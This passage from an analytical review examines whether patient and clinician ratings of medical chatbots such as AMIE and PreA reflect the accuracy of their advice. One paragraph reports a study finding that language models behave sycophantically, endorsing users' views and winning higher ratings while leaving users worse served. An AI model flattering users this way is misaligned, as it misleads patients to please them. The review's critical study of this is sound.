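Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on a final diagnosis. Two of the three then compared it with AMIE's ranked list. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (about 75%), and first in 55 (56%). The Wilson confidence intervals are 82% to 94% for the first seven suggestions and 46% to 66% for the top suggestion.

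The three percentages suit different uses. A clinician looking for possibilities to consider may find a list of seven useful if it nearly always includes the right diagnosis. A patient who reads the same list and remembers only the first entry will remember a wrong diagnosis more than four times in ten. The physicians also counted suggestions that were "very close, but not exact" as correct.

In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Many urgent care complaints clear up without treatment, and the chart then contains only what the clinician thought at the time. Brodeur and colleagues accept that this is a weaker standard. AMIE did somewhat better in the 52 unconfirmed cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but its accuracy was high in both groups and the difference was not significant.

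AMIE may also have influenced the diagnoses later used to judge it. Clinicians received its list of suggestions before the appointment. In 57% of the 44 surveys from those who had read the material, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a clinician was unsure between two causes of a cough and wrote down the one AMIE had ranked first, the diagnosis in the chart would match AMIE's. Hiding AMIE's output from the reviewers could not prevent this, because the influence was already in the chart. The problem is smaller in cases with a confirming test, though AMIE could have affected which tests the clinician ordered. The researchers could have avoided this problem by withholding the list from a random half of the clinicians.

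### Hiding which plans came from AMIE

A panel of eight physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians. Three physicians judged each case without knowing which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (*p* = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (*p* = 0.1) and safety (*p* = 1.0) of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. As with ED GOAL-AI and the doctors, finding no significant difference doesn't establish that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

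The clinicians also had more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this is why AMIE proposed broader and costlier investigations. Because the clinicians could read the transcript, the study can't show how well they would have done without AMIE's help.

To hide the source, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a language model put all the plans into one format. They then asked the physicians to guess which was AMIE's. The physicians guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. If both percentages refer to the same 98 cases, about 70% of the guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The physicians evidently recognised AMIE's work fairly often, so liking or distrusting AI could have affected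 some of their ratings.

AMIE usually named more possible diagnoses than the clinician did, and a long list can worry a patient or lead to unnecessary tests. Shortening the lists made the comparison a fairer test of judgement, but less informative about what AMIE would produce in practice.

### Physicians were more generous than patients

Patients and physicians rated the same conversations on several of the same items, including whether AMIE understood the patient's concerns, addressed them, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare. Most ratings from both groups were favourable, but physicians gave higher ratings than patients on all four of these items. Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in Google's earlier simulations.

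Patients were stricter judges than physicians on these items, even though patients can't spot a medical chatbot's mistakes and may be grateful for its attention. A patient knows what worried them and whether the conversation addressed it, whereas a physician reading the transcript can only see whether AMIE responded to the worries the patient typed. If a man with stomach pain feared cancer but never said so, a physician might think AMIE handled his concerns well, but the patient might disagree.

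The two groups may also have used different standards. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the physicians' ratings partly reflect how often ordinary history-taking falls short, as doctors interrupt patients within seconds and miss important details. Patients may instead have compared AMIE with a doctor they know and like. All eight physicians are also co-authors of the paper, so they were not independent raters. Google's parent company funded the study, and the physicians had no human conversations to rate alongside AMIE's.

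Part of the gap may arise because the researchers took the median of three physicians' ratings for each conversation but had only one patient's rating. If each physician had a 10% chance of giving an unfavourable rating, independently of the others, the median would be unfavourable only when at least two of them did so, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Patients with the same 10% chance would appear more than three times as critical. Physicians who read the same transcript will tend to agree, so the real effect was probably smaller. The researchers could remove it by comparing patients with one physician drawn at random from each panel.

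The physicians noticed gaps that patients would probably have missed. They judged the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. The results give no reason to let patients judge whether a history is complete, but they suggest that physicians are poor substitutes for patients in judging whether a patient felt understood.

### Items that patients could not or would not rate

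On the GMC questionnaire, patients gave mostly favourable answers about politeness, listening, being put at ease and explanations. But fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it appeared honest and trustworthy, and many gave a neutral answer. Unfavourable answers stayed below 10% on every item.

The neutral answers show that these patients did not just tick the best answer to every question. In interviews with 20 of them, some asked for clearer information about how data reached their clinician. These patients had signed consent forms in a supervised study at their own clinic, so patients who are given less explanation of a similar chatbot might well be warier.

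The four items that over 20% of patients could not rate were involvement in treatment decisions, the provision of an appropriate treatment plan, confidence in the care provided, and willingness to return. AMIE had instructions to leave the first two to the clinician, so "cannot rate" was the expected answer for those. Patients who did rate them may have been thinking of the next steps AMIE could suggest on request, or may have been rating the chat as a whole. The researchers could have asked a few patients to explain their answers. They could also have dropped the two items, but that would have hidden the fact that some patients rate care AMIE was not meant to provide.

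### A physician's corrections before the survey

When the chat ended, the supervising physician spoke to the patient on the same video call, answered questions and corrected any errors. This kept patients from leaving with mistakes that the physician had noticed. Patients filled in the survey after this conversation, so their ratings reflect both AMIE and the discussion with the physician.

The correction could have moved ratings in either direction. A patient who learnt that AMIE had got the date of an operation wrong might have rated it lower for an error they would otherwise have forgiven or missed. Another might have rated the whole session highly because the physician reassured them. At most six patients seem to have had a correction or addition, too few to change the averages much. But every patient talked with a physician, and this could have raised the averages, because a few minutes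 with a friendly one who has time for questions is unusual in urgent care.

The researchers could easily have solved this problem by asking a random half of the patients to complete the survey before the physician came back on the line, and the other half afterwards. Comparing the two halves would have shown how much the talk with the physician affected the answers. A delay of a few minutes would have been safe for nearly all the patients, and the physician could have spoken immediately to anyone with an urgent problem.

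Patients also knew throughout that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues warn of a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. They think it may have raised the ratings and discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. If so, supervision would have made the chats safer even when the physician did not intervene.

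### The General Attitudes towards AI Scale

Patients completed the General Attitudes towards AI Scale before the chat, after the talk with the physician and after their appointment. The scale measures attitudes to AI in general, with one part on its usefulness and another on concerns about it. The researchers averaged each patient's answers, and these scores rose after the chat (*p* < 0.001), both overall and on each part. The scores did not change significantly between the second and third surveys (*p* = 0.86).

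Since each patient served as their own comparison, the rise can't be due to different people answering at different times. It is also unlikely to be due to chance. But a small *p*-value doesn't show that the change was large. If every patient had moved up one point on a single item and changed no other answers, the *p*-value would still have been far below 0.001, even though their attitudes would have barely changed.

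The study can't show that AMIE caused the rise. Patients had just taken part in a study of AI at their own clinic, and a doctor had then talked them through it. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or felt awkward about criticising the project to people who had been kind to them. Others may have answered more favourably the second time because they had thought about the subject. A comparison group could have filled in the scale before and after an ordinary online symptom questionnaire and the same talk with a doctor. Only a larger rise in the AMIE group would then count as an effect of AMIE.

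*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), a summary written for Google, reports that patients' trust in AI increased. "Trust" is a generous term here, because the scores measured a general attitude to AI. A patient can become more convinced that AI is useful and still doubt that AMIE will keep their information confidential, which would explain why the scores rose while fewer than half the patients found AMIE honest and trustworthy.

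A rise in confidence in AI isn't necessarily a good result. AMIE's top suggestion was wrong in 43 of 98 cases, and patients completed the second survey before they could know whether theirs was one of them. If confidence rose just as much among those 43 patients as among the rest, the rise reflects their experience of chatting and can't show whether they had good reason to be confident.

### Matching ratings to diagnoses

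A study that measures the outcomes separately can also link them for each patient. For AMIE, researchers could compare the ratings given by the ten patients whose final diagnosis was missing from its list with those given by the other 88. Similar ratings would suggest that patients could not tell when AMIE had missed the diagnosis.

Ten patients are too few for a firm conclusion. About 91% of patients returned the survey after the chat, so the comparison would be between roughly nine people and 80. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' average ratings were about one standard deviation apart, which is a very large gap. Splitting the patients by whether AMIE's top suggestion was right would give more even groups, of about 50 and 39, but the gap would still have to be around 0.6 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Tan and colleagues had the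 same problem with their visit-preparation chatbot, because clinicians judged so few of its conversations unsafe.

The better a chatbot performs, the fewer failures there are to compare. Researchers can create failures by deliberately giving people wrong advice in an experiment, but they couldn't ethically do this with patients who are about to act on the advice.

### A randomised trial before specialist visits

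The AMIE study had no group of patients who saw a clinician without chatting to AMIE first. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that it therefore can't support any quantitative claim about AMIE's effect compared with usual practice. Schaekermann's October announcement has a more optimistic title, that AI "could improve patient-physician relationships". Patients and clinicians said in interviews that AMIE had made their appointments more productive. Many app users in the Berlin trial said much the same, but that trial's comparison group was just as satisfied.

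Tao and colleagues ran a randomised trial at two medical centres in China of PreA, a chatbot that takes a history before a specialist visit and writes a report for the doctor. The trial randomised 2,138 participants and analysed 2,069, according to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*. Patients and accompanying relatives who used PreA without help from staff rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who did not use it. They also found the doctor more attentive. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it.

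Both groups rated a consultation with a specialist, so the comparison is much easier to interpret than a rating of the chatbot alone. The 0.55-point gap is substantial, whereas the Berlin trial found no improvement. The results may differ because a specialist with four minutes for a new patient has more to gain from a prepared history than a doctor with a longer appointment. Physicians in Berlin also often did not read the app's report.

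For patients in the comparison group, doctors received a report containing only age and sex, so specialists unsurprisingly found PreA's reports more helpful. Doctors could also tell at once which patients had used the chatbot, and may have treated them differently. A paper form asking about symptoms and medicines might have provided part of the benefit at much lower cost. Measuring what the AI itself added would have required a third group who filled in such a form.

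PreA saved time for doctors but not for patients. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA, so their chat and consultation together took 6.6 minutes, about two minutes longer than a consultation without PreA. The extra time may be worthwhile for patients who would have spent it in a waiting room anyway, and patients evidently didn't blame the doctor for it.

Shorter consultations and higher communication ratings do not establish that PreA's reports were accurate. The reports recorded the patient's history and also suggested diagnoses and tests. The physicians who supervised AMIE warned of anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first diagnosis considered. A specialist who accepted a wrong suggestion too quickly would finish sooner, and the patient might well find the conversation easy.

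## Experiments on whether ratings follow the quality of the advice

Researchers can't safely give patients bad medical advice to test whether people rate good advice higher, so most ask volunteers to read about someone else's problem and imagine it is their own. These volunteers lack a patient's fear, pain and knowledge of their own body.

### Answers of high and low accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, came closest to testing the effect of accuracy. Their 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, gives the full results. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as highly accurate if nobody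 chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". It counted as low in accuracy if most chose "maybe" or "no".

Next, 96 volunteers from Prolific each read ten questions, with one answer to each. The answers came from 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. The volunteers did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
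|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the response (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Thought the response valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

None of the differences between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers was statistically significant, and even the low-accuracy answers scored above the doctors' on average. This is why the title refers to overtrust. But in every row, the volunteers slightly favoured the more accurate AI answers. The *p*-value for validity was 0.12 after a correction for making three comparisons, and would be about 0.06 without it. For trustworthiness, the gap was 0.20 points, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly just below zero to almost half a point. We therefore can't tell from this experiment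 whether lay readers failed to notice accuracy or noticed it to a useful degree.

The two groups of AI answers also differed less in accuracy than their names suggest. "Maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended on the situation, so an answer with three "maybe" grades and one "yes" counted as low in accuracy even though no physician had found an error in it. The physicians also knew they were grading AI. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians grade AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, the two did equally well, but physicians who knew the source gave the AI answers significantly lower grades. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew AI had written them.

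Another problem is that the high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers responded to different questions. Physicians are more likely to choose "maybe" when a question has no settled answer, such as whether medical cannabis interacts with particular heart treatments, and a reader might find a cautious reply reasonable. A better experiment would compare two versions of the same answer that match in tone and length but differ in one medical fact. In the warfarin example, half the readers would be told that ibuprofen is fine and half that it is dangerous.

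The clarity ratings are easier to interpret. Participants rated low-accuracy answers about as easy to understand as high-accuracy ones (*p* = 0.39), and in a separate experiment with 98 volunteers the low-accuracy answers scored 4.56 and the high-accuracy answers 4.53. Doctors' answers received lower clarity ratings than either in both experiments. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said it would not, and explained in clipped sentences that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote one smooth sentence saying that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who has never heard of the condition will find GPT-3's answer easier to understand, and has little other basis for judging the two.

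### Correct answers that did not reach the user

The volunteers in that experiment read single answers, so their own questions could not affect the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026, preprint 2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues had people hold the conversation themselves. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

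The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse than these people at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

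The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below the models' score when tested alone, so some of the loss occurred before users had a relevant suggestion to judge. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The rest of the loss occurred when users did not include a correct suggestion in their final answer.

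The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones. The comparison is approximate because users could also add ideas of their own. Still, if people can hardly tell good suggestions from bad within a single conversation, they are unlikely to do so when they rate the conversation as a whole.

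Two people wrote very similar messages to GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person could have fully understood this advice but had no way of knowing that mentioning the sudden onset would have reversed it.

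Bean and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, but did not ask them to rate clarity or respect. The GPT-4o group was significantly more willing to recommend them than the control group, although it had done no better on one task and worse on the other. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ showed no such increase. The control group had not used a chatbot immediately beforehand, so its answers reflect a general opinion, but the result shows that people can view a chatbot more favourably after using it even when it has not improved their decisions.

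However, participants also rated their confidence in their own choice of action, and they were more confident when they were right (*p* < 0.0001). They evidently had some sense of how well they had done. A survey question about confidence in the decision might therefore be a better indicator of accuracy than one about the chatbot's manner, though the relation may be weak.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer chatbot that asks for missing symptoms could prevent much of the first loss, but the researchers doubt that better models alone will fix the problem. They also found that simulating patients, the usual shortcut for testing this, does not work. Patients simulated by GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and did poorly on different scenarios.

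### The label "AI"

If ratings depended only on the quality of advice, identical advice would get the same ratings. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested this in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* by showing all participants the same answers to four questions, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. A third of the participants read that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together. The two studies had 2,280 participants, all online volunteers, and the 1,230 in the second study were representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity.

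In the first study, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI, rather than a physician, had written it, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the "physician" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The second study found the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow the "AI" advice. Advice labeled as coming from both a physician and an AI scored no better than advice labeled "AI" alone.

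The label had no detectable effect on how easy participants found the advice to understand. This suggests that a patient's opinion of AI affects clarity ratings less than ratings of reliability or empathy. In the second study, Reis and colleagues also offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and 19.3% of the "physician" group and 18.5% of the "AI" group saved it. The dislike of AI seen in the ratings did not clearly carry over into behaviour, although with 410 people in each group, the data are still compatible with a gap of up to about six percentage points in favour of the physician.

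Later experiments found the same bias in other forms. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians whose descriptions differed only in whether they mentioned AI. Trustworthiness fell from 3.88 out of 5 to 3.66 even when the physician used AI only for administration. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 1,502 members of an online survey panel rated the credibility of advice attributed to a human nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The human nurse scored 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT 3.21 and the AI nurse 3.13, so describing the AI as a medical specialist did not raise its credibility rating.

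Shekar's team also tested how labels affect ratings, with another 100 volunteers. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trustworthiness when labelled "Doctor" and 4.10 when labelled "AI". This 0.45 gap is more than twice the gap between high- and low-accuracy answers in their earlier experiment, though the comparison is rough because different people took part and only about 33 saw each label. The label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers or to most of the other ratings.

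*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 patients from an advisory group at Duke Health in North Carolina. They rated replies to invented patient messages, on matters from a prescription refill to a possible cancer. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.3 points higher for replies drafted by AI than for those drafted by people, and about 0.1 points lower when the reply disclosed an AI author than when it named a human one. Who drafted the reply therefore affected satisfaction more than who was named as its author, and most respondents were satisfied whatever the disclosure said.

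These effects make it harder to compare an AI with a clinician, because patients almost always know which one they are talking to. Some of the gap between ED GOAL-AI and the doctors in how heard patients felt could come from patients knowing that ED GOAL-AI was a machine. A clinic that hid this would probably get better ratings for the same conversation, but patients would have good reason to object.

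### Answer length

Yong and Chua (2024) compared ChatGPT's replies to complaint emails sent to a hospital with the replies that the hospital's staff had sent. The study used GPT-4.0, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The 188 people who rated the replies, 115 of whom worked in healthcare, were not the patients who had complained. ChatGPT's replies had a median score of 8 out of 10 for appropriateness, quality, empathy and satisfaction. The staff's replies had a median of 4 for empathy and 5 for the other three measures.

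ChatGPT's replies were also much longer, averaging 238 words against 76. Across all the replies, each extra word was associated with a score 0.015 to 0.019 points higher. At that rate, ChatGPT's 162 extra words would add 2.4 to 3.1 points, which would account for most of its advantage. But when Yong and Chua analysed the staff and ChatGPT replies separately, length predicted the score only for the staff replies. ChatGPT's replies scored well whether they were long or short. The overall association therefore arises at least partly because ChatGPT's replies were both longer and better liked, and it doesn't show that people liked them for their length.

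Even among the staff's replies, length may not have been the cause of higher scores, because a 150-word reply probably deals with more of the complaint than a 40-word one. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to pad a reply with sentences that add nothing and see whether its score rises. The experiments with HealthTap answers show that AI text can score well without being longer, since GPT-3's answers scored higher than the doctors' and were slightly, though not significantly, shorter.

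### Agreement with the user

Readers also judge advice by what they already believe. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* tested this together with the effect of labelling the adviser as a nurse or an AI. Half the participants read intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read counterintuitive advice that the researchers considered equally accurate, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48) than for a question about diet and cholesterol (0.20), and it was about the same for both labels.

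The participants' ratings were partly reasonable. People who can't check the reasoning behind advice have good grounds to be warier of being told to stay at home with chest discomfort than of being told to get help, because wrongly staying at home would do far more harm. The dietary advice, which endorsed full-fat dairy products while cutting carbohydrates, is also more disputed than the word "accurate" implies. But the result is a problem for anyone using ratings to improve a chatbot. An emergency department might want a chatbot to reassure people who don't need to come in, and people are likely to rate those answers lower.

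Chatbots can also adjust their answers to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 online participants. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. Sycophantic responses also left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. If repairing the relationship was the better course, participants gave higher ratings to the responses that served them worse.

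These were quarrels with friends and relatives, where no laboratory test can settle who is right, so the effect may be larger or smaller in medicine. But patients could easily have the same preference for agreement. A woman who is sure that her cough needs antibiotics may prefer a chatbot that agrees with her to one that explains why they won't work against a virus. If a company then trains its chatbot to raise satisfaction scores, the chatbot will learn to agree with patients even when they are wrong.

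### Clinicians and patients as raters

Lay people are poor judges of accuracy, so researchers often ask clinicians to grade a chatbot's answers, and may have them grade clarity and empathy at the same time. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (2026) describes a study in which eight clinicians, and no patients, assessed how ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini answered 15 common questions about emergency care. The clinicians agreed that the answers were clear in 79% of their ratings and empathetic in 72%.

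The clinicians did not agree on which answers were clearer or more empathetic. The intraclass correlation was −0.180 for clarity and −0.175 for empathy, and values below 0 mean less agreement than expected by chance. This measure can be low when most ratings are favourable, because there is little variation for raters to agree on, and it is unstable with only eight raters. Even so, if one clinician's view of an answer doesn't predict another's, a figure such as 79% is a poor guide to how clear a patient would find that answer.

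Tvrda, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, compared clinicians directly with stroke survivors. They gathered common questions about life after a stroke and paired text from British charities' websites with answers by ChatGPT-4o. Twenty clinicians, 20 stroke researchers and a group of 17 stroke survivors and three relatives or carers each compared five pairs, without knowing which text came from where.

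| | Clinicians | Researchers | Survivors and carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI text | 34% | 54% | 49% |
| Correctly identified the AI text | 66% | 65% | 53% |
| Rated the charity text as more empathetic | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |

Clinicians and researchers rated the charities' text as significantly more empathetic, but survivors' ratings of the two texts did not differ. Clinicians also thought the charities' text would be easier for survivors to understand, but survivors did not report the same difference. Recognising the source may partly explain the professionals' ratings. They guessed it correctly more often than survivors did, although this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11).

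The study is too small to establish that survivors perceive no difference in empathy. A study of 20 people per group can easily miss a moderate difference, and a significant result in one group alongside a non-significant result in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Each group's percentages are also based on 100 comparisons, five from each person, so the differences are less certain than they look, as with the physicians' ratings in Stuttgart. The abstract also misstates the number of times people preferred the AI text as 123 of 300 (46%). The three groups add up to 137, which is 46% of 300.

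The interviews help explain why the groups might disagree. One survivor said that his memory since the stroke made paragraphs hard to follow, a problem that a clinician reading the same page would not notice. Another said that the strongest feeling after a stroke is fear, and found it hard that a text recommending support groups left out how difficult it can be to go to one. A third thought a text on the same subject "a bit schoolteacher-ish". Survivors wanted warmth in answers about recovery, but some found an emotional tone patronising in practical information. Tvrda and colleagues suggest that professionals' idea of empathy may not match what patients need.

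Clarity depends on what the reader already knows, and a clinician who knows the word "anticoagulant" can't tell from their own reading whether a patient would find it hard. Empathy depends on what the reader is afraid of, which a clinician can only guess. Adjusting clinicians' scores by a fixed amount wouldn't solve this, because the gap between their ratings and patients' ratings doesn't always run in the same direction. Physicians rated AMIE's empathy higher than its patients did, but in the stroke study the professionals gave the AI lower empathy ratings.

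Clinicians are also susceptible to the bias that affects lay readers. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at guessing whether a person or an AI had written psychological advice, and they gave higher ratings to advice they believed came from a person. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so a clinician may have liked an answer first and then concluded from its quality that an expert wrote it. The physicians' grades of HealthTap answers are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled whether the graders knew the source, although a different group of physicians did the grading in each condition.

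### Satisfaction and technical quality in ordinary care

Long before chatbots, researchers disagreed about whether patients' ratings follow the quality of care. Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006) examined this in *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care*, a study of 236 frail older people in two American managed care organisations, which combine insurance with the provision of care. They used medical records and interviews to assess technical quality, meaning whether patients received the tests and treatments that good practice requires, against a long list of standards. Patients who reported better communication gave their care higher overall ratings, but the ratings were not associated with technical quality.

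In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton and colleagues (2012) analyzed a national survey of 51,946 American adults and used death records to follow some of them for several years. The most satisfied quarter of patients had higher healthcare spending and more hospital admissions than the least satisfied quarter, though fewer emergency visits. They also died at a 26% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for age, illness, earlier use of care and other factors. One explanation the researchers offered is that doctors who want to please their patients may agree to tests and treatments that do more harm than good.

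Fenton's study was observational, so it can't show that unnecessary treatment harmed the satisfied patients. Seriously ill people see their doctors often and may come to value them, so the satisfied patients may have been sicker in ways the survey didn't capture. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) used the same national survey but separated deaths that timely medical care can usually prevent from deaths that it can't. Satisfaction was associated with the deaths that care can't prevent but not significantly with the preventable ones, which is what one would expect if the satisfied patients were sicker. This weakens Fenton's explanation but doesn't refute it, because harm from unnecessary treatment might not fall neatly into either group.

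Two further findings by Xu's group make it unlikely that satisfaction causes death. More than half of the patients were in a different quartile of satisfaction scores a year later, so a single survey is a poor measure of the care someone received over several years. Only one of the five survey questions that made up the score was significantly associated with mortality by itself. That question was whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient, and doctors tend to spend more time with people who are very ill.

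Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) took a much more favourable view of patients' ratings in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*. They reviewed 55 studies and found mostly positive associations. Where patients reported better experiences, they also tended to follow treatment more closely, receive safer care and more preventive care, and have better outcomes. Most of these studies were observational, so, as with Fenton's, it is hard to tell whether the associations are causal.

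All three findings can be true, because comparing hospitals can produce a different result from comparing patients. Suppose hospital A gives the right antibiotic to 90% of its pneumonia patients and hospital B to 70%. Hospital A also has more nurses, who have time to explain things, and 80% of its patients give it the top rating, compared with 60% at hospital B. Patients at both hospitals can't tell whether they got the right antibiotic, so those who got the wrong one are just as satisfied as the rest. A researcher who compares the two hospitals will find that the better-rated one is safer, as many of Doyle's studies did. A researcher who compares patients within either hospital will find no relation between satisfaction and getting the right antibiotic, and Chang's patients came from only two organisations. If nurses at both hospitals give the sickest patients the most attention, a third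 researcher will find that satisfied patients are more likely to die.

Good communication can also improve care directly. A patient who trusts a doctor may mention an embarrassing symptom or keep taking a tablet with unpleasant side effects. This would produce the positive associations that Doyle's team found even if patients could not judge whether the doctor had prescribed the right tablet.

Hospital A's good ratings and good prescribing both come partly from having enough staff. A chatbot's courtesy and medical accuracy need not share a cause, because a company can quickly make a chatbot more courteous by changing its instructions without making it any better at recognising a dangerous combination of drugs. Positive links between patient experience and safety in hospitals are therefore weak grounds for expecting the same of chatbots.

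Many of the failures in Bean's study began when a user left out a symptom, and people may tell more to a chatbot that treats them with respect and asks clear questions. If so, better-rated conversations would still lead to somewhat better advice, even though users can't judge the advice itself. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with the same scenario to a warm or a curt version of one chatbot, then counting how many of the important symptoms each group mentions.

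## Who answers: refusal, illness and missing patients in acute care

Unlike an online volunteer rating medical answers at home, a patient in an emergency department may be too ill, tired or frightened to talk to a chatbot, so the study has no rating from that patient. If the missing patients would have given lower ratings than the rest, the published figure is too high. Survey researchers call this error nonresponse bias, and recruiting more patients in the same way does not reduce it.

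### From the waiting room to the data set

Pajka, Hasdianda and colleagues (2021) counted these losses in detail in *Feasibility of a Brief Intervention to Facilitate Advance Care Planning Conversations*, a study without AI. The interview they tested, a forerunner of ED GOAL-AI, was developed by Ouchi's group for seriously ill emergency patients. A physician or physician assistant encouraged each patient to discuss future care with their regular doctor, and the researchers contacted the patient again about three weeks later.

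Many patients were never asked to take part. The researchers recruited only in the daytime, on two to five days a month. They left out people who did not speak English and people in hallway beds, where interviewing was hard. They asked the treating clinicians to rule out anyone who was in acute distress or lacked capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a decision. This screening protects patients from a badly timed conversation about dying, but it also keeps the most distressed patients out of the results.

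| Stage | Patients left | Losses since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 109 | |
| Agreed | 60 | 49 refused, most often because they were tired or overwhelmed |
| Had the interview | 51 | 6 failed a test for delirium or cognitive impairment; 3 got worse or changed their minds |
| Still in the study at follow-up | 46 | 2 died; 3 withdrew as their illness became more burdensome |
| Answered follow-up questions | 30 | 16 did not respond |

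The tests for delirium (sudden confusion) and cognitive impairment began only after 25 patients had enrolled. Six of the next 35 patients failed one, although their clinicians had already cleared them to take part. If the first 25 were similar, about four would have failed.

The choice of denominator affects whether the study looks successful. Pajka and colleagues aimed for more than half of eligible patients to take part and reported 51%, which implies 51 of 100. That leaves out all nine patients who dropped out between agreeing and the interview. But three of the nine had got worse or changed their minds, and a patient who changes their mind has in effect refused. Counting those three as eligible gives 51 of 103, or 49.5%, just short of the target. Similarly, the 28 patients who completed the main questionnaire were 61% of the 46 still in the study, which is the reported follow-up rate,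 but 26% of the patients approached.

Patients can also drop out partway through a conversation with an AI. Nobody ended one of Pajka's interviews early, but six of ED GOAL-AI's 55 patients did not finish theirs. Those 55 had enrolled with a clinician's permission and were mostly White (89%), and Rahman and colleagues do not report how many others refused. In the study of HarborBot, the social-needs chatbot, only 36% of the patients whom staff approached (297 of 832) rated its acceptability.

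### How far a 90% rating could fall

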